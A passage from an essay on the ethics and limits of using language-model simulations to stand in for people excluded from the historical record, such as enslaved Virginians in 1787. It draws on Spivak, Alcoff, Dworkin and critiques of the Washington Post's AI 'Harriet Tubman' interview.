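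Much of the record remains to be searched, though. Notaries in Batavia, the Company's Asian capital, had to serve everyone, including the enslaved people who made up about half the city's population. The records of 111 Batavia notaries fill most of a collection in Jakarta that is more than a kilometre long. Researchers who simulated Batavia's enslaved people before searching these records would be guessing at things that may already be written down.

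Klein and colleagues argue that gaps in the archive "can never be 'de-biased' or modeled away", and they urge AI researchers to stop looking for a representative dataset. The invented example supports their claim where nobody knows how selective the record was. But "never" is too strong, because reweighting works where historians know the population figures and the survivors are typical. The 1930s interviews suggest that reweighting is more likely to work for family relationships than for opinions about masters.

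### Uses that survive the argument

The information argument is strongest against population simulation. A model cannot establish how many enslaved people would have accepted the three-fifths rule unless the surviving evidence already does, and it probably doesn't. The same limit applies to a simulated convention's vote if the organisers present it as what the excluded participants would have decided.

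The inequality is less of a problem when a model is used to surface arguments, because it limits what the model can reveal about people's views but doesn't affect whether an objection is sound. An organiser who wants to attribute an objection to enslaved people still has to find it in a petition, testimony or another source.

Simulations could also help researchers decide which gaps in the record matter. They could run the deliberation many times, varying the excluded group's approval from 0 to 100 per cent. If the norm fails every time, the missing opinions don't affect the result. If it passes only when more than 30 per cent of the group approves, historians can search the archive for evidence of whether approval exceeded that level.

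A model that reproduces a biased record can also be useful to a researcher who wants to study that bias. The researcher could fine-tune one copy of a model on interviews by white writers and another on interviews by Black writers, then ask both the same questions. Where the answers differed, a historian would have reason to reread the transcripts and consider what the interviewees had been unwilling to say. The Black writers' interviews in Kambhampati's sample total about 290,000 words, which is little for training but not too much for a person to read.

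## Who may speak for people who cannot answer

Even if researchers overcame the limits of the evidence and built a model that answered every question exactly as an enslaved Virginian of 1787 would have, it would not be a spokesperson for enslaved Virginians, because none of them chose it. Similarly, a pollster who knows precisely how a district feels about a bill can't cast its representative's vote.

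### Portraits and proxies

Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak's essay *Can the Subaltern Speak?* (1988) relies on a similar distinction. She takes from Marx two German words that are both translated as "representation". *Darstellung* means portraying someone, and *Vertretung* means acting as their political proxy. Spivak criticised the philosophers Michel Foucault and Gilles Deleuze for confusing the two when they claimed that oppressed people no longer needed intellectuals to represent them. In her view, this hid the intellectuals' own role in choosing and interpreting the speech they reported.

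Spivak uses "subalterns" to mean people cut off from the institutions that would give their words any effect. Her main example is sati, the burning of Hindu widows, which the British banned in Bengal in 1829. British officials presented the ban as a rescue of Indian women, while its Indian opponents claimed that the widows wanted to die. Spivak found no testimony from the widows themselves. Either side would have welcomed a simulation of a widow that supported its own account.

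Spivak's "Can the Subaltern Speak?" ends with Bhubaneswari Bhaduri, a young woman who hanged herself in Calcutta in 1926. She waited until she was menstruating so that nobody could blame an illicit pregnancy. She had belonged to an armed independence group and could not bring herself to carry out an assassination. Members of her family nevertheless remembered her death as the result of a love affair. Spivak concluded that the subaltern cannot speak. She later called that remark inadvisable and explained that speaking, in her sense, also requires a listener. A simulation can produce more words for excluded people, but readers may still interpret those words to fit the story they expect.

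It is also unclear how a simulated person could become a proxy. Townsend and Lupin describe spokespersons who gain authority by taking on the role without anyone in the group objecting, and others whom outsiders treat as spokespersons although neither they nor the group accept it. The dead can't object to a simulated delegate, so their silence does not count as acceptance.

### The cost of saying nothing

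In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, Alcoff (1991) asks whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are less privileged than oneself. Her reasons for doubt are that a speaker's social position affects what their words mean and who believes them, and that privileged people who speak for others often reinforce the inequality between them. One of her examples is Anne Cameron, a white Canadian who wrote first-person accounts of Native women's lives. In 1988 Native writers asked Cameron to "move over" because her books were making it harder for Native authors to be heard, and she agreed.

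But Alcoff rejects a general rule of speaking only for oneself, because silence also affects other people. It can leave an injustice unopposed or let a privileged person avoid responsibility. She recommends that people who want to speak for others examine their motives, how their position affects what they say, whether they will answer for it, and how it is likely to affect the people concerned.

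This is a good argument for writing about enslaved people's reasons, because a historian who refused would leave the slaveholders' account unanswered, but it is a weaker argument for having a chatbot speak as them. A historian can write "she probably feared the sale of her children" under her own name and give her evidence. When a chatbot produces "I feared the sale of my children", it adds no evidence, and it is harder to see who is responsible for the claim.

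### Agreements that nobody made

In *The Original Position* (1973), his review of Rawls, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday, but learned on Tuesday that it was valuable. A court can't force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed to on Monday.

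If enslaved delegates in a simulated convention accepted the three-fifths rule, their acceptance would not make the rule legitimate or bind the descendants of enslaved people. Simulated consent is more dangerous than simulated refusal because people could use it to excuse a rule that the real people never had a chance to reject.

Dworkin thought hypothetical agreements could still help show what is fair. In his example, poker players discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. Everyone would have agreed beforehand to abandon such a hand, but the player who is winning refuses. The hypothetical agreement does not bind him, but it shows that abandoning the hand is so obviously fair that only someone with an immediate interest in continuing would object.

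A simulated convention could provide evidence of fairness, but that evidence would have to come mainly from the reasons its participants give. Their vote adds to it only if the debate was fair and they reasoned as real people would.

Even a perfectly accurate simulation might not make the debate fair. An enslaved delegate who feared punishment, or the sale of her family, might accept a terrible bargain, and the simulation would reproduce that choice. To correct this, the organisers would have to remove her fear, but they would then be simulating someone whose circumstances never existed, and no record could show what she would have decided.

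### What a substitute cannot do

In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) reviewed 13 papers and three commercial products that explored replacing human participants with AI. One of the papers was *Out of One, Many*, which introduced silicon sampling. Fourteen of the 16 sources mentioned speed as a reason, eight mentioned cost, eight demographic diversity, and six protecting people from harm.

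Agnew and colleagues accept that better models might fix practical problems, such as invented facts and outdated attitudes. They argue that replacement would still conflict with three purposes of involving people:

- **Representation** means making people's needs and views present in a decision and responding when those views change.
- **Inclusion** means giving people power over the process. Real participants can withhold information, complain, walk out or report misconduct to the authorities. A substitute leaves those powers with the developer.
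- **Understanding** depends on a researcher's ability to imagine trading places with a participant. If an alien wandered into a laboratory and pressed "two" on a seven-point scale, the researcher would have no idea whether it had expressed a preference.

Critics find it ironic that some proposals would remedy the exclusion of marginalised communities by simulating them, since they argue that this devalues those communities' labour and experience.

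*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) also argues that models cannot replace participants, but is more positive about using models to complement them.

The most obvious reply to the inclusion objection is that a simulation of 1787 takes nobody's place. The student assembly could have invited a local business owner, but nobody can invite an enslaved Virginian from 1787. The simulation therefore avoids one harm, but it doesn't include the dead, because it gives them no power. Living people could still lose power if an institution consulted the simulation instead of Native nations, descendants or historians. Agnew and colleagues see a possible role for substitutes whose human counterparts help set the agenda and supervise them, but the dead cannot do either.

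### Three preconditions

In their paper on policy simulations, Luo and colleagues propose three conditions that a simulation should meet before it informs a policy. They worry about misuse as well as error. A simulation of immigrants might help a government design better services or find the most effective way to deport people. Someone could also misuse a simulation of the past, for example to produce simulated slaves who say they are content.

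Their conditions concern living populations, so applying them to the dead takes some interpretation.

**Developers should not treat simulations of marginalised populations as neutral technical outputs.** Luo and colleagues argue that a simulation can do deeper harm than being inaccurate, because it can put inequality into the official record as a technical finding, which seems more legitimate than open discrimination. Even a provisional result may then become a baseline for later models. Developers should therefore work with the community on the data and the checks, and disclose which differences within the group the model can't capture. If they can't do this for some groups, they should leave those groups out and state prominently that the simulation does not apply to them.

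Read strictly, this would keep any simulated vote by the enslaved people of 1787 out of policy decisions, because that community can no longer check it. In American courts that weigh original meaning, a lawyer's brief could cite a simulated convention as evidence of what excluded people would have accepted, and later briefs could cite that one. An organiser who only wanted to find arguments could avoid much of this risk by omitting the vote and marking which objections came from documents and which from the model.

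**Researchers should not simulate a community without its participation.** Luo and colleagues argue that taking value from a community's experience without its consent or any return is extractive and leads to mistakes that its members would have noticed. The community should help choose the scenarios and assumptions, check the model against its own experience, and have a formal chance to dispute the interpretation, rather than only comment on a finished simulation. Otherwise a political question about what a society owes people may become a technical one that only the modellers can argue about.

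The dead can't participate, so one option is to treat this condition as a ban on simulating them. Another is to let descendants act as trustees, who could help choose the question, decide whether anyone should speak in the first person, or stop the project. Descendants have a better claim to make these decisions than to certify that the answers are accurate, because they don't inherit their ancestors' memories. Some families do have papers, heirlooms or oral histories that would help them check, such as Ruth Middleton's embroidered sack.

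Simulations need accountability because, when one causes harm, the developer, the commissioning organisation and the policymaker can all blame one another. Luo and colleagues want the official record to identify who made each important choice. The commissioning organisation should not control the simulation's validation, and affected people need a formal way to challenge the simulation.

This condition needs the least adjustment because it applies to living people. A museum that staged a simulated convention could publish who wrote the enslaved delegate's profile, who set her word limit and who paid for the work, but it would still have to decide whose complaints to hear.

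### Who counts as a descendant

Direct descent alone is a poor test of who may speak for the excluded. Assuming 25 years per generation, someone born in 1987 has up to 256 (2⁸) ancestors eight generations back, around 1787. These can include both enslaved people and the people who enslaved them. Many African Americans also can't trace a line that far, because the 1870 census was the first to list most formerly enslaved people by name. William, the son in Lucy Buchanan's will, might have thousands of descendants or none. Descent also doesn't identify a separate group to speak for the women excluded in 1787, since everyone descended from a delegate is also descended from women.

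Museums have had to decide whom to count as descendants. At Montpelier, James Madison's plantation in Virginia, a 2018 meeting produced guidelines for working with the descendants of enslaved people. The guidelines include people whose ancestors were enslaved at the site or in the surrounding region, and also welcome people who feel a connection but have no known family link. In 2021 the foundation that runs Montpelier agreed to share its board equally with a descendants' committee, but did so only after a public dispute in 2022. Madison's notes are the obvious source for a simulated Constitutional Convention, so this committee would be a sensible group to approach, though it could speak for only some of the people the Convention excluded.

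Native nations have a different kind of claim because many still have governments that can appoint their own representatives. The Native American Graves Protection and Repatriation Act of 1990 gives lineal descendants the first claim to human remains, followed by tribes connected to the remains by land or culture. Since 2024, its regulations have required museums to obtain consent before allowing research on the remains. The law does not cover simulated ancestors, but it shows that institutions can rank competing claims and respect a refusal.

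No such arrangement lets descendants speak as their ancestors' proxies. Descendants have their own interests and will sometimes disagree. A committee that can permit a museum to proceed still can't consent to the Constitution on behalf of an enslaved delegate.

### An interview with "Harriet Tubman"

In July 2023 the Washington Post published an "interview" with a simulation of Harriet Tubman, who escaped from slavery in Maryland and returned repeatedly to lead others out. The reporter, Gillian Brockell, used Khanmigo, a learning tool from the education charity Khan Academy. The tool also simulated Winston Churchill and Genghis Khan.

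According to 21Ninety, Brockell was relieved that the bot used modern conversational language. It asked her questions, and part of her wanted to answer sincerely. But it said little about Tubman beyond what most Americans learn in high school, and it failed some of the newspaper's accuracy checks. In *Poor facsimile*, the AI ethicist Abhishek Gupta notes that the article also faulted the bot for not engaging with critical race theory. A simulation faithful to Tubman's lifetime could not have discussed this scholarship, which developed decades after her death.

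A different Tubman bot, on the website Character.AI, made the more basic mistake of introducing itself as "Born in Maryland in 1922", a century too late, in Gardner's *Harriet Tubman Chat Transcript*.

People of Color in Tech's *The Washington Post Published An Interview With AI Harriet Tubman* (2023) reports that many people called the interview unethical and exploitative. Kaitlyn Greenidge, features director of Harper's Bazaar, rejected the idea that an algorithm could approximate Tubman's consciousness. Black Enterprise's *Khan Academy Is On The Wrong Side Of History And Intelligence* objects that the dead can't consent to the use of their names and likenesses and that the makers of such bots seem to care little about living Black people.

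The prominent critics were journalists and editors, not historians. But the month before, Benton (2023), co-director of the Northeast Slavery Records Index, had tested the technology for a related purpose. He asked three AI programs about five documented enslaved people and two localities, and found that the answers ranged from "hesitant incompetence to assertive mendacity". Those programs are now obsolete, and newer ones would probably make fewer factual errors.

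Making the chatbot more accurate would not resolve the objection about consent. That objection also applies to biographies and films about Tubman, however, so it can't be decisive by itself. The chatbot differs from a biography mainly in that it uses "I" and has no identifiable author who is responsible for each sentence. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, warned against using the chatbot to check facts, but a student would reasonably take a first-person answer as information about Tubman.

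Harriet Tubman had no biological children, so a rule that only direct descendants may speak for her would leave nobody to consult, although her siblings have living descendants. She could not write, but some of her own words survive. In 1855 she told the journalist Benjamin Drew that she "grew up like a neglected weed". In EdSurge's *Should Students Chat With AI Versions of Historical Figures?* (2024), Jared Ten Brink, a doctoral student in education, says he wants people to look at primary sources without an AI version as a filter.

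### People who acted

Bunk's *People, Not “Voices” or “Bodies,” Make History* criticises the whole idea of "giving voice" to the people of the past, because it reduces a lifetime of action to something said at one time and place and implies that the scholar sponsors or even owns the voice. The essay adds that the tragedy of slavery was slavery itself, not the shortage of enslaved people's voices in archives. A chat about courage with a simulated Harriet Tubman would hardly convey the raid she helped lead in South Carolina during the Civil War, which freed more than 700 people.

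The essay's most serious charge is that "giving voice" leaves out power. It ridicules the belief that the powerful would act justly if they heard about other people's hardships. A simulated convention could encourage the same belief. The delegates of 1787 protected slavery even though they knew that enslaved people objected to it. Many of them owned people and profited from their work. If a simulated enslaved delegate wins the debate with a good speech, readers may conclude that the real Convention protected slavery out of ignorance.

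Leaving the record as it stands is not neutral either, because courts and schools will go on using it. But organisers could change it without simulation by spending the same money on editing petitions, indexing wills or publishing freedom suits. These documents would show what excluded people did as well as what they said. If organisers still wanted a model to suggest missing objections, they could print its suggestions beside the documents in a list signed by themselves, without inventing a speaker.
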